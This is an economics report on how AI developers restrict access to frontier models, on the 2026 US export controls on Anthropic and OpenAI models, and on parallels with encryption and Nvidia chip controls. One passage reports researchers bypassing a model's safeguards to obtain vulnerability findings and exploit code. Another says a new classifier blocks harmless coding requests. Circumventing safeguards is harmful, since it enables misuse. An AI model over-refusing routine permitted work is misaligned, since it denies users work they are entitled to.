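A company that controls something its rivals need can weaken them by supplying it on worse terms or not at all. Economists call this vertical foreclosure, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) applies the idea to AI models. AI developers sell both access to their models and products built on them. A start-up whose code scanner runs on Claude, for example, competes with Anthropic's Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Daybreak products also scan code, and approved customers may use their Daybreak access in services for others only through a separate partner programme.

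Besanson's basic model has one developer, which runs its own application and sells access to several rival ones. The quality of a rival's application is αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the quality of the model service it receives, e is the rival's own effort and α is the weight on the model. The developer can lower q without changing the price of access, for example by giving rivals slower responses or tighter usage limits. It gives them worse service than its own application gets when

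αms₀[(1 − s₀) + s] > pρη/q.

The left side is what the developer gains by winning customers from rivals. It depends on the profit margin m on the developer's own application, that application's market share s₀ and each rival's share s. The right side is the revenue the developer loses when rivals stop buying access. It depends on the access price p, the chance ρ that a rival takes part and how strongly that chance responds to quality, η. The temptation is therefore greatest when the developer's application is profitable, access is cheap and rivals can't easily leave.

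Besanson then adds restricted models. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted and public models, as a share of the restricted one's capability. Exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted one. The developer and its chosen partners build on the better model, and everyone else loses customers to them. The developer's gain from this foreclosure rises with τ as long as some customers are excluded, and rises with κ as long as there is a gap. Besanson expects this advantage to last longer than one based on faster service, because competition among public models doesn't remove it.

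For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Besanson put τ at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity and κ at 0.95. The product of the two is above 0.2, the level at which Besanson proposes closer scrutiny unless the developer is sufficiently open about its reasons. (With about a dozen partners among more than 300,000 business customers, κ was really much closer to 1.)

The argument about exclusivity includes the customers the developer wins by excluding a rival, but omits an important cost, which is what the rival would have paid for the restricted model. Suppose a scanner company's use of Mythos would earn Anthropic a profit of 30, and without Mythos the company would lose customers worth 100 in profit to whoever served them. Excluding the company would be profitable only if Anthropic won more than 30% of that business. Some customers would go to other scanners, and the company could apply to OpenAI. Besanson's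 model has only one developer and treats such switching in a simplified way.

The model's numbers, which Besanson describes as illustrative, deserve little weight. The paper reports a service gap of about 0.27 for Google, the largest in the comparison. But with the values it gives for Google, including 20 rivals, the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.084, whatever the market shares.

### Predictions and the safety-based reply

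Besanson makes six predictions. Four concern ordinary service:

- A developer's own applications will get better service than customers of its API, especially if it competes with them in many products.
- Its assistant will steer more requests to its own tools when outsiders can't easily observe this.
- The gap in service will widen once customers are locked in.
- The harm will be greatest where applications depend most on the model.

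There is little evidence on any of these. Before the release of Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied having done so deliberately. Besanson points out that ordinary capacity limits or workload changes could look the same from outside and leaves the question open.

The other two predictions concern restricted models. The first is that customers' results on capability tests should fall into two clusters, one for those with access and one for those without. The second is that this gap should last longer than gaps in service. Fable and Mythos show two clusters in offensive cybersecurity, but restrictions motivated by safety would produce them too. The cybersecurity gap remained in late 2026, while the gap in other work lasted only about two months, from the launch of Mythos Preview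 to that of Fable 5. Nobody has systematically measured gaps in service, so the second prediction can't yet be tested.

The areas in which the safeguarded model remains weaker are better evidence of Anthropic's motive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had about 54% of its market in early 2026 by the estimate Besanson cites, and it competes with products such as Cursor that use Claude through the API. Withholding coding ability would have hurt those rivals most, but Anthropic sells them Fable for coding and restricts cybersecurity and biology instead. This choice fits a concern about misuse much better than a plan to weaken competitors. Such a plan is harder to rule out for security products, where Anthropic's own scanner runs on the restricted model.

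Besanson accepts that safety can justify restricting access. If an unrestricted release would cause expected harm E, and the restriction prevents a share G of it, the benefit is EG. The restriction is worthwhile if EG exceeds what customers and rivals lose from weaker competition. If G is close to zero, the developer is excluding rivals and using safety as a pretext.

Since outsiders can't observe G, Besanson proposes that large developers that restrict a model should have to publish their reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and set out the technical conditions for a wider release. A programme that meets all three obligations would be presumed legitimate. Besanson judged that Project Glasswing met them in April 2026, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, included Google and Microsoft, and promised a broad release once safeguards were ready.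 The release of Fable two months later partly fulfilled that promise.

The three obligations are easier to check than G, but a developer could meet all three with a restriction that prevents very little harm. The second obligation is also hard to apply now that hundreds of organisations want access. The one-person testing firms that Anthropic's credential rules exclude may need the restricted model as much as large firms do. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This standard is so broad that a refused competitor would struggle to show it had been treated unfairly.

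## What developers did when the US government limited their customers in 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice restricted who could use a new frontier model, which is the closest thing yet to a direct test of the theory. Neither developer changed its prices in response. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it withdrew its two best models from everyone. When it restored the one that had been public, the price was the same but the safeguards blocked more requests. OpenAI first sold its new models only to about 20 government-approved customers, then opened them to the public two weeks later at the same prices.

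### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving either model to foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, without an export licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026).

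Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed on sale, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening. That left Opus 4.8 as the best Claude model anyone could buy.

A nationality check at login would not have been enough, because companies also reach models through API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A firm with an American account might pass on requests from an engineer in Toronto, and Anthropic would see only the firm's API key.

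On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Under the first letter, Anthropic had to know the nationality of every user, but for these partners it now had to know only which organisation was asking. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 this way, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

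For the next few days, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, but nobody could use the version with more safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

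The table shows the best models each group could obtain from the two companies.

| From | Seller | US public | Foreign public | Approved organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| 26 June | Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5, for over 100 US organisations and their foreign staff |
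| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, for about 20 customers |
| 1 July | Anthropic | Fable 5, with stricter safeguards | The same | Mythos 5, for a set of US organisations |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | The same | The same models |

The order of 12 June was about nationality, but American and foreign members of the public had the same choice of models throughout.

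### Was there a good reason for the controls?

Lutnick said he was worried that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. A narrower event prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials had some reason to worry about what the models could do without those safeguards. Anthropic had found that Mythos could write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company had also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis but accepts that the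 models' reported offensive capabilities gave the government's finding of risk some factual support.

Anthropic replied that this bypass gave an attacker nothing new. When it tried the same tasks on weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards blocked only out of caution.

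The company had an interest in this result, but outside experts largely sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

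Anthropic's tests show only what an attacker gained from one bypass, and officials may have been more worried about what the next one would allow. Even so, barring foreigners was a strange remedy, because nationality is a crude guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, American criminals would have kept their access and a British bank's security team would have lost it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration favoured exporting advanced chips to China.

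Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Others thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had written "the legal predicate" for the order.

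The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies, which it had apparently never used, and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries. Neither fits a ban on all foreign nationals very well. The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. A customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops this objection.

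Export rules don't treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct its source code. The department could reply that a customer can extract some of the model's abilities by distillation, but it is hard to see why that should count for more. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

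### GPT-5.6 and its 20 approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the models to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations also got versions with relaxed safeguards.

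OpenAI accepted the limit on its customers as the quickest route to a general release. But *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing the new model's customers company by company, with no law or oversight.

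The limit covered more than dangerous capability. OpenAI held back all three models, including Terra, which it described as comparable to the existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. Customers off the list could still buy GPT-5.5, so for two weeks they paid about twice as much as approved customers for similar performance. Under the theory, a capability cap would have withheld only Sol and let everyone buy Terra. OpenAI did not explain whether officials had objected to the smaller models or whether it wanted to launch all three together.

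The public got all three models on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated them. OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part in the approval (Quartz, 2026). ChatGPT users needed at least the Plus plan to use Sol (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

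### Does the White House choose the customers?

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relayed the claim that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. A developer would need the agreement of a new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, before bringing partners into a launch.

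A White House official denied this, saying that the administration does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz. The accounts of Gold Eagle all come from CNBC's unnamed sources, so they are weak evidence of how it works.

Both versions could be partly true. A developer may be legally free to choose its partners and still be afraid to refuse a request from the department that took Fable off the market in June. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and stated that it was not a licensing requirement. But HSF Kramer doubts that developers could safely decline when the government can impose export controls at the last minute.

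The government finished the details of that review in August and showed them to the large AI companies at a meeting, but did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of the contents based on accounts from people who knew about the meeting. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though neither condition appears to be clearly defined. The list of "trusted partners" who get early access is also secret, so a company left off the list can't find out why.

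Open-weight models appear to fall outside the review. If so, the review can delay the best closed models without delaying the alternatives excluded buyers would turn to. Some developers of open models still worry that customers will prefer closed ones that look "government-approved". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it covers internal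 controls and independent audits, not who may buy a model. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked.

In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) found many proposals from the leading companies but no clear rules. As of early December, no published federal rule specifies who may buy access to Claude or GPT. The developers therefore still decide, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can overrule them in an evening.

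### How the companies' responses compare with the theory

Unlike the seller in the theory, both companies had already built their models when the limits arrived in June, and the limits lasted less than three weeks. These events can show how a seller handles finished products, but not which models it would build if it expected the limits to last. The government favoured organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure, so the approved customers were not a random sample. Without sales figures for those weeks, nobody outside the companies can tell how many excluded customers settled for a weaker model and how many left.

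As written, the order of 12 June was a capability cap on foreign nationals, who could still buy any model up to Opus 4.8. According to the earlier result on caps, Anthropic should have left its prices unchanged and blocked only foreign nationals from models above Opus 4.8. But it had no way to detect customers' nationality, so it applied the cap to everyone.

A calculation made for this report shows how easily a ban on selling to some buyers can lead a seller to withdraw a product altogether. In the running example, suppose a law forbids selling some buyers any version with quality above 0.6, and the seller can't tell which buyers these are. Offering a better version raises the seller's profit by at most 0.08 per customer. If the law applies to half of all buyers, an expected penalty of 0.16 for each illegal sale is enough to make every better version unprofitable. If it applies to one buyer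 in ten, the penalty has to be 0.8, just above the full price of the top version. Criminal penalties are much larger than the price of an AI subscription, so even a few forbidden customers would make a seller withdraw the product.

In the same example, capping a random half of buyers at 0.6 costs the seller half as much as capping everyone, so the seller would pay up to 3.2% of its profit for a check that reliably identified the capped half. Anthropic may have started to prepare such a check. During the controls, it changed its privacy policy so that it could collect customers' citizenship and nationality, and HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order. The government lifted the controls before Anthropic sold Fable using such a check, so there is no evidence of what it would have charged if only Americans could buy.

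Prices fit the theory's prediction for a cap. Fable 5 cost the same after the controls as before. Anthropic's statements about the controls mention no change in the price of Opus 4.8, even though it was the best model that customers who wanted Fable could still buy from the company. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol during the preview. DataNorth AI's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* lists the same prices for the general release, and the prices of Terra and Luna didn't change either. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because a company that expects a limit to end within weeks has little reason to revise its price list.

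Anthropic changed the public version's safeguards instead. Its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers therefore paid the same price in July as in June for a slightly less useful model.

Lower quality fits the liability model if the seller's cost includes the threat of another shutdown. The model also predicts a lower price, but the price did not fall, perhaps because most customers rarely encounter the classifier. In the model, the seller responds to the harm its customers might do, whereas Anthropic seems to have been responding to what the government might do, since it was blocking something it considered harmless and available from its rivals.

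The threat of losing access may also have reduced what foreign customers would pay, even after the controls ended. In the running example, the keenest buyer gains 0.04 by moving from the version with quality 0.6 to the top one. If adapting its software to the top version costs 0.03, moving is worthwhile only if the buyer expects access more than three-quarters of the time. This assumes the buyer pays for the top version only while it is available and otherwise goes back to the lower one. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked that partner countries help set such controls instead of having them imposed, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The screening model leaves out this effect because it takes buyers' valuations as given.

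Permission tiers multiplied in the months after the controls, but both companies were already moving toward them. Before June, OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, three days before the order, it planned to expand access soon through "a broader trusted access program". The models were also getting better at cyberattacks, and stricter public safeguards left more security professionals in need of an exception. Either change could explain the new tiers without government action.

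The government's influence is easier to see in who got the top tier first. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to the other American and international partners in Project Glasswing. More than a week later, only a narrow set of American organisations had access to the model.

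## How buyer restrictions changed encryption software and AI chips

The controls of June 2026 ended too soon to show what a seller builds when it expects a limit to last. Encryption software and AI chips provide better evidence. For most of the 1990s, US companies could export only weak encryption, and since 2022 Nvidia has needed a licence to sell its best AI chips in China. In both cases, sellers made versions that met the limit, and the largest sellers kept offering better ones to unrestricted buyers, broadly as the theory of capability caps predicts. But weak encryption modes left over from the export rules later put users of strong encryption at risk too, and the US government lowered the limit on chips so often that designing a chip to meet it became a bad investment.

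### Two editions of a browser

A browser protects card numbers and passwords by scrambling them with a secret key, a string of binary digits, or bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a home computer in 2004 could try them all in under two weeks. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

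From 1992, US companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits, so the strength of the encryption a customer could buy depended on where they lived. Netscape, then the leading browser company, responded with two editions, a 128-bit one for domestic customers and a weaker international one. According to SillyDog701's *Encryption Level*, a page on a hobby site about Netscape, the international edition used 40-bit keys from version 3.0 to 4.51 and 56-bit keys from 4.6 to 4.7, after the government relaxed the limit.

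The international edition was therefore at the cap before and after the cap moved, which fits the prediction that capped buyers will bunch there. In the running example, only the most eager capped buyers bunch at the cap, while the others choose a cheaper, weaker product. Netscape's foreign users all got the same strength because a longer key costs almost nothing to provide, so the company had no reason to make an edition weaker than the law required.

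The strongest version stayed on sale in the United States. Microsoft (1996) also offered 128-bit encryption in Internet Explorer 3.0, but only to users in the United States who first completed an online affidavit. This check was much lighter than those for today's permission tiers, because users could pass it by making a false statement. It still took some effort, which Americans who saw no need for strong encryption could avoid by using the standard edition.

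A committee of the US National Research Council found in 1996 that many other companies weakened their domestic products because they needed to sell to an international market, even though no law limited what they could sell at home. The fixed cost of maintaining a second edition can explain why some companies did this and others did not. As a made-up example, suppose a second edition costs $50,000 a year to maintain and each domestic customer would pay $2 more for strong encryption. A company with 100,000 domestic customers would earn an extra $200,000 from the strong edition, so it keeps it. A company with 10,000 would earn only an extra $20,000, so it sells the weak edition to everyone. Limiting what foreigners may buy can therefore also take the strong edition away from domestic buyers if the seller has few domestic customers.

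### Strong encryption for approved banks

In 1997 the US government let Netscape provide 128-bit encryption abroad for banking. *Netscape, 128-bit export*, a copy of the company's announcement, explains that banks that completed a certification process could run Netscape's server software with strong encryption and received a special certificate from VeriSign. When a foreign customer's browser connected to one of these banks, the certificate switched on 128-bit encryption.

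Customers who already had Netscape Communicator didn't need to download anything new. The international edition could already use strong encryption, but only with an approved partner. It was a restricted version of a better product, as Fable is of Mythos, and the seller could lift the restriction for one use at a time. The bank needed approval but its customers did not, so the burden fell on organisations that could easily bear it. In 1999 the government extended the exception to online merchants, insurers and healthcare organisations.

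Officials had also wanted a way to read encrypted messages when necessary. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes proposals for "key escrow", under which a government-certified third party would hold a key to every device. In New America's view, the evidence against these schemes was overwhelming by 1997. The limit on key length was also becoming less useful. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key with a machine that cost about $250,000. Netscape's international edition moved to 56-bit keys only after that.

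In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued rules that allowed companies to export strong encryption widely. InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser* reports that Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages. From version 4.72, Netscape stopped making separate weak and strong editions. If it had been using the weak edition to charge more for the strong one, it would have had a reason to keep both. It dropped the weak edition as soon as it could, so it had probably made that edition only because of the law.

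### What the weak versions left behind

Web servers had to communicate with both editions, so their operators kept support for export-grade encryption, and many never removed it. Browsers and servers use public keys to agree on a secret key, and the old rules had also limited these public keys to 512 bits. By 2015 keys this short were cheap to break. That year researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited the remaining support for export-grade encryption. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick some browsers and servers into using the short keys, even when both supported strong encryption.

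The attacks worked on Americans as well as foreigners, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing an export edition. In the screening model, a cap on some buyers leaves the top version unchanged, under the assumption that each buyer's version works independently of everyone else's. That assumption failed here. The strong browser kept its 128-bit keys but was less secure than it seemed, because it had to work with servers that still accepted weak keys.

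### Chips built to fit under a limit

The first US controls on AI chips, issued in October 2022, required a licence to sell a chip to China if it was above a set computing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which were about as fast at AI calculations but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, well below the limit. Those customers could more easily do without the lost data-exchange speed than without computing speed.

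In October 2023 the government closed this route by removing the test for data exchange. The new rules limited total processing performance, the official measure of chip speed, and speed relative to the chip's area, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence too. Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes as specially designed to meet the US limits. For a chip of the H20's density, the rules applied from a total processing performance of 2,400. The H20 scored about 2,370 and the H100 roughly 15,800.

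That is bunching almost exactly at the cap, but only in the quality that the rules measured. The H20 could read data from its memory faster than the original H100, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. A cap on a single measure therefore pushes sellers to improve the product in other ways. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that the published thresholds do not account for memory size or bandwidth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or connection speed, according to the company's quarterly report for the period to July (Nvidia, 2026).

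| From | Limit on sales to China | What Nvidia offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips that are both fast and quick to exchange data | A800 and H800 | On sale for about a year, until the rules changed |
| October 2023 | Total speed, and speed relative to area | H20 | $4.6 billion of sales in early 2025, before the next change |
| April 2025 | Also memory bandwidth and connection speed | No replacement | $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments |
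| August 2025 | Licences for some H20 sales | H20 | About $60 million of sales |
| February 2026 | Licences for some H200 sales | H200 | $2.4 billion of sales from late July to late October, then none |

The same change can be very expensive for a company that has already made the product. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter. H20 sales before the change had provided about a tenth of its $44.1 billion revenue, so it lost a substantial product line almost at once.

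Nvidia might not design another chip of this kind because, according to its report, new controls may apply by the time the product is ready. When Nvidia was later allowed to sell the H200, it didn't need a new design because it already made that chip for other customers. This fits the earlier example with fixed costs, where a seller would keep a finished version but not build a new one.

### A fixed cap on a moving frontier

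A fixed limit becomes tighter as technology improves. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds that the 2025 controls limited exported chips to a level of performance that Nvidia's chips had surpassed in 2020. A later policy change raised the limit to a level they surpassed in 2024. The comparison assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside US jurisdiction sells an equivalent chip.

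To see how this affects a seller, suppose that in the running example the cap stays at a quality of 0.6 while the cost of providing any given quality halves, and then halves again. As before, whether a buyer faces the cap is independent of the buyer's valuation. The results are derived here.

| Cost of quality | Top version | Price of the 0.6 version | Capped customers who buy at the cap | Profit lost on capped buyers |
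|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.39 | 40% | 6% |
| Half | 2 | 0.345 | 70% | 34% |
| A quarter | 4 | 0.3225 | 85% | 61% |

The cap still doesn't change what other buyers are offered, and their best version keeps improving. But most capped customers now want more than they can have, including many who were satisfied at first. The capped version gets a little cheaper because it costs less to make. The cap may hardly affect a seller at first, but the seller could eventually lose most of its profit from capped buyers, even if none of them switches to a rival.

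Nvidia's experience is consistent with this, though the government also tightened the rules. The company has kept introducing new chip designs about once a year. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, had shipped by November 2026, and Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, more than double the figure a year earlier. There is no sign that the controls have harmed its best products. This is only weak support for the theory, because demand outside China grew so fast that Nvidia would probably have kept improving its best chip whatever happened in China.

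### Licences without many deliveries

Under the Commerce Department's case-by-case licensing of chips such as the H200, companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and the department approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures come from records that a House committee released in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The approvals cover chips from Nvidia and AMD. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 75,000 from Nvidia. The records list all the approved chips as not shipped.

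By then, the Chinese government was the tighter constraint. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology and has restricted imports of the H200. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that a US official had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had been delivered. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China had since approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licences.

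Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, which was only about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. In November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200 chips were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for approval from Beijing. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

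Nvidia says it has no competitive product that both the US and Chinese governments will let it sell widely to data centres in China. It can still sell less powerful products in China, such as gaming chips. A seller restricted by two governments can offer only what both allow, which here may be too little to support any data-centre version. China's competition regulator has also preliminarily found that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them "degraded products", which the US controls required it to do.

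Each H200 chip sold to Chinese buyers has to pass through the United States for inspection, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when it arrives. Nvidia said in its report for the period to July that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. A seller with no rivals would usually pass on at least part of such a cost. Chinese buyers can use domestic chips instead, and their government encourages them to, so Nvidia probably had little room to raise its price.

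### What trade limits do to product ranges

Economists have studied other limits on who may buy, mostly in trade. *Access to High-Income Countries and Product Innovation* (Yu, 2023) studies Chinese firms after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and foreign governments removed quotas on its exports. Some firms were more exposed to the quotas than others, so Yu could compare how many new products they launched. Better access to rich countries led firms to launch more, and accounts for 26.35% of the rise in product innovation between 2000 and 2007.

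This supports the prediction that a seller will offer fewer versions when its market shrinks. Much of the effect came from higher revenue, as the fixed-cost model suggests. But firms also learned about new kinds of product from their customers in rich countries, and the model leaves out this learning. An AI developer that loses a group of customers may similarly lose a source of knowledge about what to build next. Yu's evidence is about opening a market. Closing one might have a smaller effect, because firms would not forget what they had already learned.

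Limits on quantity can instead raise the average quality of what is sold. When quotas on Chinese textiles ended in 2005, the quality of US textile imports from China seems to have fallen. A cheap shirt and an expensive one use up the same amount of a quota, so an exporter with a small quota will ship expensive shirts. In a calculation for this report, the seller in the running example may serve only 40% of potential buyers instead of the 50% it would choose. It drops its weakest versions and raises the price of each remaining version by 0.01 without changing its quality, so the average quality it sells rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

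The H200 licences work like a quota because they allow each company a set number of chips, which gives Nvidia a reason to sell the best chip the licence allows. Anthropic's limits on how many people may use a permission tier could have a similar effect within a customer's team, since the customer would give the seats to the staff who gain the most from them.

Other studies measure trade instead of product ranges. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper on the US Census Bureau's website, finds that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. Using the 2014 US restrictions on exports to Russia as a natural experiment, it also finds that American firms became less likely to export the targeted goods there. Exporters of controlled products differ greatly in size, which matters if only the largest can afford to make a separate version for restricted buyers.

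*Throwing sand in the chips* (2026) combines data on US controls aimed at China with monthly trade figures for semiconductor products. US chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. This equipment may help Chinese companies make their own chips, though it doesn't directly replace the Nvidia chips they can't buy. Restricting one country's sellers can therefore improve the barred buyers' outside option over time, whereas the screening model treats that option as fixed.

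None of these studies measures whether a cap on some buyers changes the quality or price of what others can buy. The prediction that it has no such effect therefore rests on the theory and on individual cases such as Netscape's and Nvidia's.

### Products that leave the seller's hands

Buyers take possession of a chip or a program, but not of a hosted model such as Claude or GPT. Nvidia says it has no physical control of its products after selling them, so it must rely on customers and partners to follow the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip controls assume someone can check who is using a chip, detect shipments through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power. The controls provide no way to do any of this. In November 2026, California's attorney general was investigating whether Nvidia's advanced chips had reached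 China, according to EconoTimes.

A rule against selling chips does not affect chips already delivered, so customers who expect such a rule have a reason to buy early. A developer can monitor a hosted model and withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, so customers who expect to lose access have a reason to avoid depending on the model.

A change in the rules also costs the seller of a hosted model less. Anthropic lost sales during the controls, but it had no stock that it could sell only to foreign buyers, and it could use the idle computers elsewhere. A capped version can also cost less to make, because an AI developer can often add a classifier or change its settings, while Nvidia had to design and manufacture a different chip for each set of rules. Hosted sellers are therefore more likely to respond to a new cap with a new version, and less likely to drop that version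 when the cap changes.

A developer can also switch off an old model or an old set of safeguards for all its customers at once, whereas nobody could make every server operator in the world remove export-grade encryption. Open-weight models are more like the browsers, because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The US government could make chips more like hosted models. Nvidia warns that the government may require mechanisms that track chips and slow or disable them if they are used in an unauthorised place or way. This would make a cap on chips easier to enforce but could also reduce what buyers would pay. After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features of this kind, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 chip had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia says the H20 has none.
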